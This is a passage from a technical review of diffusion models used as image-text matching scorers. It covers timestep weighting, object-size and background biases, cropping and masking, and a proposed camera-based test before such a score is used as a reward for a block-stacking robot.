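| Colours of two objects | 95% | 53% | 56% | 63% | 55% |
| Position | 89% | 42% | 33% | 34% | 35% |
| Counting | 91% | 57% | 53% | 61% | 97% |

On its own pictures, Stable Diffusion 3 is right at least 89% of the time on every task. On the older versions' pictures, its accuracy on the two-object task falls by an average of 38 points, based on 234 pictures. Its accuracy on the position task falls further, but that drop is much less certain because there are so few pictures. The 33% accuracy on version 1.5's pictures is two correct answers out of six, and the 42% is eight out of 19, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 64%. None of the six pictures from version 1.5 shows an object to the right of another.

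The 113 position pictures by Stable Diffusion 3 are better evidence. They don't seem to contain an easy clue, because no CLIP model scores above 35% on them, compared with 25% for guessing. On the 44 that show one object above another, the relation in the robot's goal, Stable Diffusion 3 was right 86% of the time. But its overall accuracy was 89% in one test and 82% in another from the same paper, both with 30 draws.

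The sets differ in image size as well as style. The older versions generate images at 512 pixels and Stable Diffusion 3 at 1,024. Shrinking Stable Diffusion 3's own images to 512 pixels lowered its counting accuracy to about its level on the older versions' images, so image size alone could explain the loss on counting. Image size can't explain most of the loss on the object and colour tasks, because shrinking lowered accuracy only from 98% to 92% on two objects and from 98% to 97% on the colours of two objects.

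Some diffusion classifiers can recognise objects in an unusual style. Clark and Jaini tested them on photographs altered to give an object the texture of something else, such as a cat with elephant skin. Stable Diffusion 1.4 identified the shape in 72.5% of them and Imagen in 84.4%, compared with 51.6% for CLIP. But that test involves recognising single objects, which the older versions also do well in Self-Bench. It doesn't show that they could identify the correct arrangement in an unfamiliar style, and Stable Diffusion 2.0's score of 34% on position suggests that they can't.

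### Does better drawing go with better recognition?

Models that draw a task well also tend to recognise it well in their own pictures. Jeong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between the share of pictures a model drew correctly and its accuracy on those pictures.

The correlation is based on 18 data points, one for each of three models on six tasks, which Jeong and colleagues print in a shorter workshop version of the study. Much of it comes from differences between tasks, since single objects are easy both to draw and to recognise, while positions are hard in both respects. Subtracting each task's average from the figures leaves a correlation of about 0.53, which is a better measure of whether the stronger generator is also the stronger classifier. However, this is based on only three models, and they don't always follow the pattern. For example, Stable Diffusion 3 draws the right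 number of objects twice as often as version 2.0 but recognises the number in its own pictures slightly less often (91% against 95%).

### Understanding or familiarity

A model can be highly accurate on its own pictures without understanding what they show. Suppose the prompt is "a frisbee below a horse" and the model draws the frisbee above the horse. The model generated that picture from the prompt, so it may well give the picture a high probability under the same prompt.

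In an idealised case, a program picks one of several captions at random and draws a picture x from the model's own distribution p(x | c). By Bayes' rule, the best possible guess at the caption is then the one with the highest p(x | c), even if the model consistently swaps "above" and "below". In the real procedure, guidance changes how the pictures are drawn and the noise-prediction error only approximates the probability, but the score should still tend to favour the caption used to make the picture.

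The score does more than trace pictures back to their prompts. If that were all it did, it would be equally accurate on the filtered and unfiltered pictures. But Stable Diffusion 3 matched 72% of all its position pictures to their original prompts, and 89% of the correct ones. For version 2.0, the figures were 63% and 84%. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the classifiers do distinguish correct prompts from incorrect ones.

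The same figures also suggest that some tracing takes place. Stable Diffusion 3 chose the original prompt for 72% of the 400 position pictures it drew, or 288. About 101 of these were among the 113 pictures that annotators judged correct, so about 187 were among the 287 they rejected. That is roughly 65% of the rejected pictures, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the rejected pictures were only ambiguous, for example because half of an object was missing, and may have shown the right arrangement. The 65% could therefore reflect recognition, tracing or both.

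Pictures that clearly depict the opposite of their prompt would show whether the score depends on the picture's content or on the prompt that generated it. The reversed caption should score higher in the first case, and the original prompt in the second. Correct pictures can't separate these explanations because their original prompt is also the true description. Self-Bench's published accuracies don't include this comparison, since they always treat the original prompt as the right answer.

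Stable Diffusion 3 scores above chance on relations in VisMin and SPEC, whose images it didn't generate, so at least some of its knowledge carries over to images from other sources. Familiarity also helps. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* describes a study called MiPO, which found that diffusion classifiers do better on concepts that are common in the generator's distribution. Better coverage of rare concepts also made the classifiers more accurate.

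### Why the noise level matters

It is much easier to tell whether a caption fits at some noise levels than at others. Jeong and colleagues illustrated this with a Stable Diffusion 2.0 picture of a parking meter and a teddy bear. They added different amounts of noise and had Stable Diffusion 3 clean up each version, once with a correct caption and once with a wrong one. In Stable Diffusion 3, the noise level t runs from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise.

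- At t = 0.1, both captions gave back almost exactly the original picture. The network could see what was there and ignored the text.
- At t = 0.96, the caption strongly affected the result, but the network drew over the original picture.
- Between about 0.73 and 0.93, the network changed the picture to fit the caption and kept much of its structure.

The block scenes should behave similarly, with mid-range noise hiding the colours but not the outlines. Under extreme noise, the network has to predict the whole scene from the caption. The error still measures how far that prediction is from the real picture, but the prediction may be wrong about the table, the camera angle and the lighting as well as the blocks. An unfamiliar style makes such mistakes more likely, which may be why the effect of style depends on the noise level.

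The useful range of timesteps depends on the model and the task. For photographs of pets, Li and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion was most accurate around timestep 500 of 1,000 when they used a single timestep. On Self-Bench pictures made by Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 2.0 got some answers right at every timestep. On pictures made by version 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3 got none right at more than half of the timesteps, especially the early ones and on the object tasks. Those tasks offer 80 or 101 captions, so guessing would also score only about 1%. The early timesteps therefore seem uninformative rather than systematically misleading.

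An uninformative timestep can distort the comparison between captions, because each caption shifts the prediction slightly for reasons unrelated to the picture. An equally weighted average gives these shifts too much influence. In Stable Diffusion 3, the velocity conversion multiplies the errors by (1 − t)², which is 0.81 at t = 0.1, 0.07 at t = 0.73 and 0.005 at t = 0.93, so it shrinks the errors most at the timesteps where the caption matters.

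Noise-prediction errors also shrink under heavy noise in the older versions of Stable Diffusion, so this shrinkage can't fully explain why Stable Diffusion 3 is more sensitive. Jeong and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that Stable Diffusion 3 may suppress some timesteps because its training data was smaller, more heavily filtered and closer to human preferences.

Using only the best timestep doesn't work well either. With Stable Diffusion 2.0 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Wang and Chen found that averaging over five timesteps was about 23 points more accurate than using timestep 500 alone.

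### Learning the timestep weights

A better solution is to keep many timesteps but replace the equal weights in the average error with a learned weight w(t). For example, suppose the reversed caption's error minus the goal caption's error is −0.5 at t = 0.2, −0.1 at t = 0.5 and +0.3 at t = 0.8. With equal weights, these differences add up to −0.3, so the reversed caption has the lower total error. Weights of 0.2, 1 and 3 change the sum to +0.7, which gives the goal caption the lower total instead.

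Jeong and colleagues describe the weights with a cubic polynomial:

w(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + a₃t³

Fitting the four coefficients uses 5% of a benchmark's labelled pictures, validation uses another 5%, and accuracy is reported on the rest. The fitting adjusts the coefficients to make the right captions more probable. It uses stored errors from 100 timesteps rather than running the diffusion model again, so it takes less than a minute for up to 1,000 pictures.

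The polynomial keeps the weights smooth across timesteps, which matters when a benchmark of 400 pictures provides only 20 for fitting. Fitting a separate weight for every timestep could overfit those 20 pictures. But the formula allows negative weights, and at a timestep with a negative weight, a larger error would count in a caption's favour. Anyone using this method should therefore check the fitted curve as well as the accuracy.

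These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3 medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, attribute binding | +9 | +8 | +35 |
| CLEVR, position | −3 | +2 | +16 |
| What'sUp, part A | −1 | +4 | +12 |
| What'sUp, part B | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| What'sUp, COCO photographs | +5 | +5 | +4 |
| What'sUp, GQA photographs | +5 | +1 | +5 |
| SPEC, counting | +2 | 0 | +5 |

The largest gain was Stable Diffusion 3's rise from 63% to 98% on CLEVR binding. On part A of What'sUp, it rose from 30% to 42%, or from 7% to 23% after correcting for guessing. This is a real improvement but still far too low for a reward, and reweighting the errors can't recover information they don't contain.

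To check whether the timestep weights compensate for unfamiliar images, Jeong and colleagues generated pictures with each model from the benchmarks' captions and used CLIP's image vectors to measure how far these were from the benchmarks' own pictures. For Stable Diffusion 3, the weights helped more on benchmarks where this distance was larger. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.75, but with only seven benchmarks. The older versions of Stable Diffusion didn't show this trend, even though version 1.5's pictures were further from CLEVR's than Stable Diffusion 3's were. CLIP's distance also reflects what the pictures show, not just their style, so the link between unfamiliar style and timestep weights is plausible but unproven.

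### Upper bounds are not test results

Jeong and colleagues also report much larger improvements on Self-Bench, where they fitted the weights on all the data and measured accuracy on the same pictures. When Stable Diffusion 3 was tested on pictures made by the older versions, its accuracy rose from 33% to 95% on position and from 41% to 73% on two objects. They present these figures as upper bounds and conclude that the model's low accuracy comes from poor weighting rather than a basic limitation.

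The position result can't support that conclusion. The fit used a separate weight for each of 100 timesteps, but the older versions supplied only 25 correct position pictures with three wrong captions each, so the weights had only 75 conditions to satisfy. Because the weights were freely adjustable, a solution to all 75 would almost certainly exist even if the errors were random numbers. The result for two objects is more informative because it covers 234 pictures with 100 wrong captions each, though it still measures only how well the weights fit pictures they were trained on.

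### Simpler fixes that failed

Clark and Jaini learned weights for 20 ranges of timesteps on CIFAR-100, then looked for a simple curve of the same shape. The formula they found, w(t) = exp(−7t), worked well for both Imagen and Stable Diffusion on ordinary image classification. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of objects, a close variant of this formula raised Imagen's accuracy from 56.1% to 68.9% and Stable Diffusion's from 71.4% to 73.0%. Learned weights added only about one more percentage point on average, and weights learned on one dataset also worked on others.

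The formula did not carry over to Stable Diffusion 3, where Jeong and colleagues found it worse than equal weights on eight of nine tasks. Position accuracy on CLEVR fell from 62% to 51%, about the 50% expected from guessing, and accuracy on part B of What'sUp fell from 40% to 29%. Only colour binding on CLEVR improved, from 60% to 75%.

This may not be a fair test of the original method. Clark and Jaini applied the weighting formula to the error in the predicted clean picture, whereas the equations of Jeong and colleagues apply it to the error in the predicted noise. These two errors differ by a factor that depends on the timestep. The original version therefore gives late timesteps more influence than equal weighting of noise errors does, while applying the formula directly to noise errors gives them far less. The weight then falls from 0.5 at t = 0.1 to 0.006 at t = 0.73, so most of the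 informative range hardly affects the score.

Dropping the early timesteps alone gave mixed results. When Jeong and colleagues used only t = 0.5 to t = 1, counting accuracy on Stable Diffusion 2.0's pictures rose from 57% to 66%. Accuracy on part A of What'sUp changed only from 30% to 31%, and on CLEVR binding it fell from 63% to 59%. The learned weights did much better on both of these tests, so how the later timesteps are weighted also matters. Relying on late timesteps may also strengthen the bias towards the wrong object that Fathi and colleagues found under heavy noise.

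Another approach is to give the model a word for the unfamiliar style. Jeong and colleagues used textual inversion, which learns the vector for a made-up word from example pictures. They trained the word on prompts of the form "a clear photo in the style of S*" and then added "in the style of S*" to every caption. Accuracy on part A of What'sUp rose from 26.5% to 29.3%, but colour binding on CLEVR fell from 59.1% to 57.1%. One possible reason for the mixed results is that the new word may lower the prediction error under both the right and the wrong caption, leaving the difference between them unchanged.

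*Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) proposes averaging over a window of timesteps chosen separately for each class. A shared window would be safer for the two block captions, because different timesteps would make their errors differ for reasons unrelated to the blocks.

### Pictures from a simulator or a robot's camera

A robot's camera picture is cross-domain for every image generator, so Stable Diffusion 3's 89% on its own position pictures is weak evidence of how well it would check the blocks. The model that draws the best stacks could be a worse scorer. Pictures from a simulator probably look more like CLEVR's rendered scenes. On CLEVR, learned weights nearly solved colour binding but improved position by only 16 points, and the robot's goal depends on both.

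Low-resolution cameras can also reduce accuracy. When Clark and Jaini shrank ImageNet photographs to 64 × 64 pixels, Stable Diffusion 1.4's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 34.6%, and at 32 × 32 it fell to 15.5%. Enlarging a small picture to the network's input size doesn't restore the lost detail.

The robot's score will probably need its own timestep weights, fitted with the same diffusion model on labelled pictures from the same camera. Because the reward is used to compare pictures, the program should weight the difference between the reversed caption's error and the goal caption's error at each timestep.

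As with fine-tuning, the labelled pictures must include swapped scenes as well as correct ones, or the fitted weights may favour the goal caption for every picture.

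## How large objects and backgrounds outweigh the detail that matters

The noise-prediction error sums squared differences over the whole latent, with every position counting equally, so a region's influence grows with its area even if the region is irrelevant to the caption. Timestep weights don't change this, because they only adjust how much each noise level counts.

In this invented example, the latent is a 64 × 64 grid with 4,096 positions, and a small object covers 100 of them. The right caption gives a clearly lower error on the object, but the wrong caption gives a very slightly lower error at the other 3,996 positions, perhaps because it shifts the network's prediction toward a brighter table.

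| Region | Positions | Lower error per position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 100 | 0.020, right caption | 2.0 |
| Everything else | 3,996 | 0.001, wrong caption | 4.0 |

The wrong caption wins by 2.0, although its advantage at any one position is a twentieth of the right caption's. The object would have to cover at least 196 positions, a 14 × 14 square, for the right caption to win. That square is 112 pixels wide in a 512-pixel picture.

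More draws wouldn't help if the same shift appeared in every one. The shift is only a problem because it favours the same caption at nearly every position. If it favoured one caption or the other at random, the 3,996 small differences would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.06.

### Replacing a large object or a small one

Fathi and colleagues used pictures from ComCO to test how much an object's size matters. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) built this dataset from 3D models of 72 everyday objects in *CLIP Under the Microscope*. Each picture in the test shows two to five objects, one clearly larger than the rest. The wrong caption replaces one object with something that isn't in the picture.

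| Largest object's place in the right caption | Object replaced in the wrong caption | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The largest | 95.3% | 99.7% | 75.6% |
| Last | A smaller one | 58.5% | 76.8% | 48.2% |

If each question offers one right and one wrong caption, as the description suggests, guessing would score 50%. In that case, when the wrong caption replaces a smaller object, Stable Diffusion 2 is only slightly better than guessing and Stable Diffusion 3 is no better. The drop appears in two quite different diffusion models, but its size is hard to compare because Stable Diffusion 3 starts lower and can't fall much below 50% without systematically scoring the wrong caption higher.

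OpenCLIP also loses 23 points, even though it doesn't add up errors over the picture. Abbasi and colleagues had already found that CLIP models favour large objects. They compared the vectors of four-object pictures with those of single-object pictures. For a CLIP model trained on LAION, the large object accounted for 85% of the matches. They suggest that a large object has more influence on the final vector because it covers more of the patches into which the image network divides the picture.

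The same CLIP model also favoured whichever object came first in a caption. When a caption named four objects, the first accounted for 64% of the matches and the last for 4%. This matters for the test by Fathi and colleagues because their two conditions change the word order as well as the size of the replaced object.

Fathi and colleagues blame object size, based on which objects have the most error. With correct captions, they compared the error on the largest object with the average error on the others. The ratio of the two followed nearly the same curve across the timesteps whether the caption named the largest object first or last. With wrong captions, the replaced object had more error than the others if it was the largest, and less if it was small.

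This evidence is weaker than it seems. As with the error maps of the carrot and the eggplant, a region with a large error under both captions may barely affect the choice between them. The two curves would therefore look alike even if word order affected the small difference in error that determines the choice. A more direct explanation for the drop is that replacing a small object changes the error at only a few positions, so small shifts elsewhere can outweigh that change.

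Size still seems the more likely cause, because an object's area directly affects the sum. But Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenCLIP share a text network, and Abbasi and colleagues found that the order of objects in a prompt also affects how prominent each one is in generated pictures. To separate the effect of size from that of word order, a test could also replace the largest object when the caption names it last.

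Results for pictures with only two objects would partly answer the question without new captions. With two objects, the small one comes first whenever the large one comes last, so the replaced object has the same place in the caption in both conditions. The published accuracies are averaged over all numbers of objects, so they don't show this comparison.

For the robot, reversing the caption changes the expected colour of both blocks, so a good match on one block can't easily offset an error on the other. The larger risk is that the table, the wall and the robot's arm outweigh both blocks in the score, because they fill most of the picture.

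### Backgrounds that conflict with the object

The background test uses ImageNet-B, which Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues introduced in *ObjectCompose*. ImageNet-B keeps the object in a photograph and changes the background. Fathi and colleagues used 525 photographs from 20 classes and added a version with no background.

| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
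| Generated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Generated from an automatic caption | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| None | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Stable Diffusion 2 loses 15 points with conflicting colours and 19 with conflicting textures. The paper's text gives OpenCLIP's drop as about 2 points, but the table shows 5.5 and 7.4. The gap between OpenCLIP's colour and texture results is about 2 points, which may explain the mistake.

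Even with the corrected figures, the diffusion classifier loses more than twice as many points as OpenCLIP. But it also starts from a lower accuracy, and the ratio of right to wrong answers falls to about a quarter of its original value for both models. Stable Diffusion 2 gives about 10.7 right answers for every wrong one with the original backgrounds and 2.6 with conflicting textures, while OpenCLIP goes from 39 to 9. These two conditions therefore don't clearly show that the diffusion classifier relies more on the background.

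The pictures without a background are better evidence for that claim. Removing the background lowers Stable Diffusion 2's accuracy by ten points and OpenCLIP's by less than one. A background generated to suit the class raises Stable Diffusion 2's accuracy by more than five points, so the model apparently gets useful information from the surroundings. Objects on blank backgrounds may also be unlike the diffusion model's training images, which could explain part of the drop.

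Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy falls from 42.1% with the original backgrounds to 26.7% with conflicting textures, a loss of more than a third of its correct answers. As in the size test, the effect has the same direction in this newer model, but the model's low starting accuracy makes the size of the drop hard to interpret.

### Why adding up the error can still work

Diffusion classifiers don't always depend heavily on the background. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion models from scratch on labelled pictures and compared them with ResNets, a standard image classifier, trained on the same data. One dataset, Waterbirds, shows water birds mostly on water and land birds mostly on land. On the group of pictures where each classifier did worst, the diffusion classifier scored 79.4% and the ordinary ResNet 32.2%.

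Their explanation is that an ordinary classifier can get most training pictures right from the background alone, and further training then teaches it little about the birds. A diffusion model has to predict the noise on the bird as well as the background, so it keeps learning about both.

This doesn't contradict the results of Fathi and colleagues, who compared Stable Diffusion with a contrastive model trained on a large and varied collection of captioned pictures. But it shows that adding up the error over the whole picture isn't a flaw in itself. Suppose 19 out of 20 water birds appear on water, but only 1 out of 20 land birds does. Seeing water should then make "water bird" 19 times as likely relative to "land bird", whether the water fills half the picture or nearly all of it. For a perfect denoiser, the differences in error across the water would add up to exactly that much evidence.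 A real network also makes small mistakes at every position, and their total can grow with the area.

In a simplified test with artificial data, Li, Kumar and Pathak also found that the generative method can lose its advantage. It relied on the feature that most consistently predicted the label, and when they made the feature that truly determined the label much noisier, it did worse than the ordinary method. The order of the blocks may be an equally unreliable signal for today's diffusion models, which would give the background more influence over the result.

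### Cropping the picture

The simplest correction is to crop the picture around the blocks before scoring it. In the invented example, cropping the picture to a quarter of its width and height and enlarging the crop to fill the grid widens the object from 10 positions to 40, and it then covers 1,600 positions. If the differences per position stay the same, the right caption's advantage rises from 2.0 to 32, while the wrong caption's falls from 4.0 to 2.5. The crop has to include both blocks, and it should come from the camera's full-size picture so that the enlarged blocks keep their detail.

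Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *VGDiffZero*, tested cropping on a related task. An object detector proposes several regions of a photograph, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 has to choose the one that a phrase describes. They either cropped the picture to each region or kept its full size and masked everything else. On the validation set of RefCOCO, a standard benchmark for this task, the results were:

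| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random region | 15.6% |
| Cropping | 26.0% |
| Masking | 27.2% |
| Both errors added together | 28.0% |

Masking was slightly better on most of the test sets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that masking keeps each region's position in the picture. Position could matter for phrases such as "the cup on the left".

Cropping might still work for the blocks despite these low scores. Liu and colleagues compared the raw errors of different regions, which favours whichever region is easiest to denoise, whereas the robot's program can compare two captions for the same crop. They also didn't test swapped captions, so cropping remains a promising but untested way to improve the scoring of arrangements.

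### Masking the error

Instead of hiding parts of the picture, a program could show the network the whole picture and leave some positions out of the sum:

E(c) = Σᵢ mᵢ · (εᵢ − ε̂ᵢ(c))²

Here mᵢ is 1 at the positions that should count and 0 elsewhere. In the first example, a mask that covers the small object and 200 surrounding positions would give the right caption an advantage of 2.0 and the wrong one 0.2. Because the network still receives the surroundings as input, this should avoid some of the harm that Fathi and colleagues measured when they removed the background. This proposal needs its own test on swapped scenes.

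The mask could come from an object detector, but if the detector can reliably find the red and blue blocks, a program can compare their positions directly, and the matching score adds little.

A diffusion model can also produce a mask itself, though only a rough one. Kong and colleagues split a word's effect on the prediction into a value for each position, then used these values to outline objects in photographs. They scored each outline by the area it shared with the true outline, as a percentage of the area covered by either. Marking the whole picture scored 15%, their method 34%, attention maps 35%, and their method combined with attention maps 43%. Their method tended to pick out distinctive details, such as an elephant's eyes and tusks, and miss the rest of the object.

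### Counting the positions where the captions disagree

Another proposal is to build the mask from the two captions under comparison. Couairon, Verbeek and colleagues (2022), in *DiffEdit*, developed a suitable method for editing pictures. To turn a horse into a zebra, their program has to find the part of the picture that should change:

1. It adds a medium amount of noise and predicts that noise once with "horse" in the caption and once with "zebra".
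2. It measures how far the two predictions differ at each position, removes extreme values and averages over ten noise samples.
3. It rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 and keeps the positions above 0.5.

The predictions differ mostly on the animal's body and very little in the background. The mask usually extends a little beyond the animal, which helps with editing and would do little harm in scoring. For the blocks, the program would compare predictions under the goal caption and the reversed caption, then add up the error only inside the mask.

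Positions where the two predictions are identical already cancel when the program compares the captions' errors, so the mask would help by dropping the thousands of positions where the predictions differ slightly. If the captions change the predicted background as much as the blocks, the mask will include the background too. Rescaling the differences is also risky because the largest becomes 1 even if both captions produce almost the same prediction everywhere. A program should therefore check the size of the differences first.

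The closest published test uses the variant of the relative score that squares the distance between the predictions with and without the caption. Squaring gives large local changes more influence than small widespread ones. A change of 0.1 at one position counts as much as a change of 0.01 at a hundred positions. Kong and colleagues tested this variant with Stable Diffusion 2.1 on ARO:

| ARO task | Guessing | OpenCLIP | Noise-prediction error | Squared distance |
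|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 50% | 64.6% | 62.9% | 72.0% |
| Relations | 50% | 51.4% | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| COCO scrambles | 20% | 32.8% | 23.5% | 40.1% |
| Flickr scrambles | 20% | 40.5% | 33.2% | 49.3% |

The improvement is large on every task, but it may not come from better use of the picture. Because the variant's score doesn't depend on whether the prediction got better, a natural caption might score higher by changing the prediction more, whatever the picture shows. The results for individual relations fit this concern. On "wearing", where the reversed caption is usually nonsense, the variant scored 84% and OpenCLIP 45%. On "beneath", which is closer to the block problem, the variant scored 50% and OpenCLIP 90%, though probably on very few pictures. A paired test such as Winoground would show how much of the improvement depends on the picture.

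### Placing the noise instead

Wang and Chen also give the important regions more weight by learning the noise. With 16 labelled photographs of each pet breed, a network that adjusts the noise to each image improved accuracy on its own, and adding a noise pattern shared across the dataset improved it further.

Wang and Chen also used CLIP to compare the noised pictures with their class names. On all four datasets, the match was weaker with the learned noise than with random noise, so the learned noise seems to hide more of what identifies the object. But this doesn't show that the noise falls mainly on the object, and the error is still summed over the whole picture.

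For the robot's reward, a fixed crop around the workspace is the easiest of these corrections to try. It covers the same number of positions in every picture, although any clutter inside it still affects the score. A mask that changes from picture to picture could change the reward just by covering more positions, for example when a block is closer to the camera. Dividing by the mask's size would reduce that effect, but a very small mask would then give a noisy score.

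## Testing the score before using it as a reward

A better crop and better timestep weights may improve the matching score, but we still wouldn't know what a robot would learn with it as a reward. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) used a denoising score as a reward. Its method, TADPoLe, trains simulated people, dogs and robot arms from a short text prompt, without any examples of the desired behaviour.

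### How TADPoLe computes its reward

After each action, the program renders a picture and adds one noise sample at a timestep between 400 and 500. An unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.1 then predicts the noise with the prompt and without it. The reward has two terms:

A = ‖ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)‖²

R = ‖ε − ε̂(no prompt)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(prompt)‖²

R is the relative score for a single noise sample. A is the squared distance that Kong and colleagues used to choose captions. The program combines them as

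r = symlog(2000 · A) + symlog(200 · R)

where symlog(x) is log(1 + |x|) with the sign of x. It hardly changes small values and compresses large ones.

The larger weight is on A, which measures how far the prompt moves the prediction, regardless of whether the prediction improves. When Luo, He and colleagues reversed the two weights, a simulated person still learned to stand, but its walking score fell from 226 to 3. They expect A to be large when the picture fits the prompt, because the network then recognises something it can develop further. This is plausible when the alternative is an unrelated picture, but the swapped block scene contains the same recognisable objects as the correct one.

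Suppose the goal prompt moves the prediction equally far on both block scenes, so that A is 0.00016 for each. The prediction improves on the correct scene, where R is 0.00016, and gets worse on the swapped scene, where R is −0.00048. The correct scene then gets a reward of 0.31 and the swapped scene gets 0.19. A picture gets 0 if the prompt doesn't change the prediction, so a robot that has not yet stacked anything would increase its reward by stacking the blocks in the wrong order.

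Few of TADPoLe's tasks depended on arrangement. Most prompts for the simulated bodies named a pose or a movement, such as "a person kneeling". The reward did respond to some details. With the prompt "a person standing with hands on hips", the simulated person learned to put its hands there, and with "hands above head" it raised them. Of the 12 robot-arm tasks, only four had prompts that place one object relative to another:

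| Prompt | Success signal only | With CLIP reward | With TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| pushing a white mug towards the coffee machine | 46.3% | 4.0% | 18.6% |
| pushing a soccer ball into the net | 12.7% | 5.3% | 25.0% |
| inserting a peg into the slot | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| placing an object on the shelf | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 50.6% | 20.8% | 42.2% |

In all the robot-arm experiments, the simulator added its own reward when the robot completed the task, so the diffusion model's score was never the only signal of success. On average, the robots did better with the simulator's reward alone than with TADPoLe added, although with TADPoLe they succeeded 40% of the time at opening a door, a task that was otherwise unsolved. None of the four tasks above has a natural swapped version, since a robot can't easily push the coffee machine towards the mug. Luo, He and colleagues also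 warn that the reward may reflect the noun in a prompt but not the details of the goal, which can leave the robot standing still.

Later diffusion rewards rely more on video. *TeViR* (2025) builds its reward from an entire expert attempt generated by a text-to-video model, and *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses video diffusion. No published study appears to test an image or video diffusion reward on wrong arrangements of the right objects, so the benchmark results are only indirect evidence about the block problem.

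### A test with the robot's own camera

A direct test needs a few hundred labelled pictures and no robot training:

1. Photograph at least 100 correct scenes with the camera that will supply the reward, varying the clutter, the lighting and the position of the blocks.
2. In each scene, exchange the two blocks and take a second picture without changing anything else. Then remove the blue block and take a third.
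3. Add the final pictures from the robot's early attempts, and have a person label each one as correct, swapped, missing a block or another failure. Staged scenes may leave out mistakes the robot actually makes.
4. Use some of the scenes to choose the crop and the timestep weights, and keep the rest for the test. All pictures of one scene belong on the same side of this split.
5. Compute the relative score of every test picture under the goal caption, using the same list of noise samples and timesteps throughout.
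6. Pair correct pictures with failed ones and report how often the correct picture scores higher. This is the pairwise accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. Report it separately for swapped scenes, missing-block scenes and other failures.

The pairs should include pictures from different scenes, because a learning algorithm compares attempts whose backgrounds may differ. Accuracy on pairs from the same scene is also worth reporting. If it is much higher than on pairs from different scenes, the model picks up a signal that differences between scenes obscure.

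A hundred scenes give only a rough answer. Pairing every correct picture with every swapped one makes 10,000 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each picture appears in 100 of them. By a standard approximation, a pairwise accuracy of 60% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 68%.

A single accuracy for all failures can hide the one that matters. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, showed this with Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots against an instruction. Their robot had to open the middle drawer, and a "wrong-object failure" meant that it opened the upper one instead. Robometer scored successes above failures in 85.0% of pairs, but above wrong-object failures in only 53.9%. Wrong-object failures made up about 17% of all failures, so the overall figure is

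0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% ≈ 85%

The many attempts in which the robot achieved very little were easy to reject, and they account for most of the 85%.

The test should also use several wordings of the goal. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models the same robot videos with differently worded instructions that meant the same thing. GPT-5.1 gave both a failing and a passing score to 15% to 30% of the videos, depending on how much the wording changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 5% to 16%, and two models trained to score robot videos did so for 3% to 11%. The researchers didn't test diffusion models, but the small caption models that failed when "the" appeared in a new place give reason to expect a similar problem.

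### Subtracting the reversed caption

The same pictures can test a second reward, the swapped-prompt difference:

D(x) = E(x, reversed caption) − E(x, goal caption)

The difference in error between the two captions is positive when the goal caption gives the lower error. Taking the difference removes the offset that both captions share, as mean-erasure does for CLIP. The recommendation to use it as a reward is inferred from results with paired captions, since nobody appears to have trained a robot on it with a diffusion model.

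The main supporting evidence comes from Anudeep and Poddar, who report that mean-erasure raised a small CLIP model's image score on Winoground from 11.25% to 64.5%. However, after the correction, the two image choices in an item amount to the same comparison, so guessing passes 50% of the time instead of 25%. The corrected score is therefore about 15 points above chance.

The difference D can rank scenes correctly even when the model is biased toward one caption. Suppose a bias of 2 toward the goal caption on every picture raises D from +1 to +3 for the correct scene and from −1 to +1 for the swapped one. A diffusion classifier would choose the goal caption for both pictures and fail the text score. As a reward, D would still rank the correct scene higher. But a pass mark of zero would accept both scenes, so the program should set the pass mark using labelled pictures.

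A similar subtraction failed when Luo, Xu and colleagues tried it with Robometer. They took the score under the instruction for the requested drawer and subtracted the score under an instruction that named the wrong drawer. The difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Robometer's scores reflected that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction meant. Even when the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to videos in which the robot opened the middle one. Subtraction removes an offset shared by both scores, but the difference is useful only if the model connects the changed words with the right object.

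A diffusion model could fail in the same way, given the weak results for spatial relations. If D ranks correct scenes above swapped ones in only about half of the pairs, changing the pass mark won't help.

The missing-block scene still needs its own check. The program could use Yu and Gao's object-by-object relative scores for this, and would reward the robot only if the picture passed both checks.

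### What an accepted scene is worth

A score that looks useful in pairwise comparisons may still make a poor judge of success when success is rare. Suppose 10% of the final scenes are correct and the other 90% are wrongly arranged. The score accepts 70% of the correct scenes and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 scenes:

| | Scenes | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 70 |
| Wrongly arranged | 900 | 360 |
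| Total | 1,000 | 430 |

Only 70 of the 430 accepted scenes (16%) are correct. If the scores of correct and incorrect scenes follow bell curves of equal width, this scorer has a pairwise accuracy of about 71%, which would be a good result for a diffusion model on swapped scenes.

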